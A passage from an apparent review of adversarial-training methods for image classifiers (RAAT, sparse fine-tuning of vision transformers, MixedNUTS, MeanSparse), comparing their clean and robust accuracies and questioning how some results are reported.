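RAAT beat plain adversarial training by 0.8 points on clean images and 1.2 under AutoAttack. Its lead under PGD, a weaker test, was more than twice as large, at 2.7 points. RAAT beat consistency training by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. It also needs at least two attacks per image in each pass, while plain adversarial training needs one.

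On the wide network, RAAT's clean accuracy was practically the same as the baseline's, and its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher. The paper's summary row can make the method look better because it reports the better result from two versions separately for each measure. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, the row combines RAAT's 87.54% clean accuracy with the 52.10% robust accuracy of a variant whose clean accuracy was only 82.80%.

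A second comparison covers nine rival methods on CIFAR-100, with scores copied from other papers. RAAT has the highest mean of clean and robust accuracy, 42.09%. But it beats only three of the nine on both measures, and each of the other six beats it on one. For example, a 2021 method called MAIL has higher clean accuracy than RAAT (60.74% versus 58.53%) but lower robust accuracy (22.44% versus 25.65%).

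Copied scores are also hard to trust. Another table in the same paper, for PreActResNet-18, lists MAIL at only 46.50% clean and 16.70% robust accuracy on the same dataset. Max-margin training has identical scores in both tables, although the tables are supposed to cover different architectures.

The best evidence for Robust Alignment comes from adding it to ReBAT, a 2023 method that already uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Plain adversarial training with weight averaging had higher clean accuracy, 83.50%, but its robust accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Robust Alignment seems to improve a strong method slightly, though it does little to restore the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

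### Updating a few weights

If adversarial training harms clean accuracy by disturbing useful weights, leaving most weights unchanged might help. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, using vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They ran one pass of adversarial training and recorded the size of each weight's gradients. They then went back to the pretrained network and trained only the 5% of candidate weights with the largest gradients.

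In a fully trained robust network, setting the top 5% of weights to zero lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%.

The table compares the method with full adversarial training and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. ViT-B, ViT-S and Swin-B are vision transformers, and Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small images in 200 classes. The table lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

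| Network and dataset | All weights | Sparse fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04%, 41.16% | 82.55%, 41.61% | 79.51%, 38.63% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09%, 40.53% | 78.13%, 38.47% | 75.57%, 34.97% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00%, 35.92% | 67.37%, 33.20% | 67.29%, 29.85% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14%, 22.58% | 62.60%, 21.80% | 60.78%, 19.76% |
| ViT-B, Tiny ImageNet | 58.82%, 14.92% | 54.40%, 14.34% | 55.53%, 4.89% |

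Sparse fine-tuning is consistently more robust than LoRA and usually more accurate on clean images. But full adversarial training is the fairer baseline for the trade-off, and its clean accuracy was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than sparse fine-tuning's in every comparison but one. In that comparison, which used the TRADES loss on ViT-B, sparse fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 86.24% to 87.00% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.38% to 41.04%.

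Varying the number of trained weights gave a similar result. Training 1%, 5% and 100% of ViT-B's weights gave clean accuracies of 81.51%, 82.55% and 85.04%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 40.82% and 41.61%. Freezing weights therefore does not preserve clean accuracy the way ARREST's limits on activations seem to. The method mainly saves memory. It lowered peak use from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes, about 15%, but did not make training faster.

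The full-training baseline may also have room to improve. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B was less robust than every ResNet-18 baseline in the earlier table, although it has far more weights and was pretrained on ImageNet.

### Changes to a finished network

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine a standard classifier with a robust one without retraining either. For each class $i$, the combined probability is

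$$(1-\alpha)\, s_i + \alpha\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the robust network's probability. The standard network contributes only its answer, so $s_i$ is 1 for the class it chooses and 0 for the others. If the two networks disagree, the robust one wins when its probability for its own choice exceeds its probability for the standard network's choice by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.6$, this threshold is about 0.67. Suppose the robust network misclassifies a clean cat image as a dog, with probabilities of 0.45 for dog and 0.40 for cat. Its lead of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the final prediction is the standard network's correct answer. On an attacked cat image, the standard network predicts dog, but the robust network assigns 0.85 to cat and 0.05 to dog. Its lead of 0.80 exceeds the threshold, so the final prediction is cat.

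This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. But if an attack reduced the robust network's lead to 0.4, the combination would give the wrong answer even though the robust network alone was right. MixedNUTS therefore first transforms the robust network's logits, using three adjustable parameters, to widen the gap between confident and unconfident predictions.

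On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the best single robust model and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. It therefore classifies more images correctly on average than that model unless attackers alter more than 90% of them. Bai and colleagues had to adapt their attacks to the combination because the standard network's all-or-nothing answer has no useful gradient. MixedNUTS still has an advantage in resources, since it runs two networks on every image and the standard one can use a different architecture and more training data.

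In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) change the activations inside a single robust network. They compute each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, then replace values close to the mean with the mean. If the mean is 0.50 and the chosen range is 0.05 on either side, 0.47 and 0.53 both become 0.50, while 0.60 stays the same. They argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can still exploit them.

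MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network by 1.6 points under AutoAttack, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Under the adapted attack described earlier, however, the modified network was less robust than the original. Both tests controlled for architecture, weights and training data. With MeanSparse, small changes within the range no longer affect the output, so the gradient there is zero, which interferes with attacks that follow gradients. A zero gradient would also stop the network from learning, so Amini and colleagues added the operation after training.
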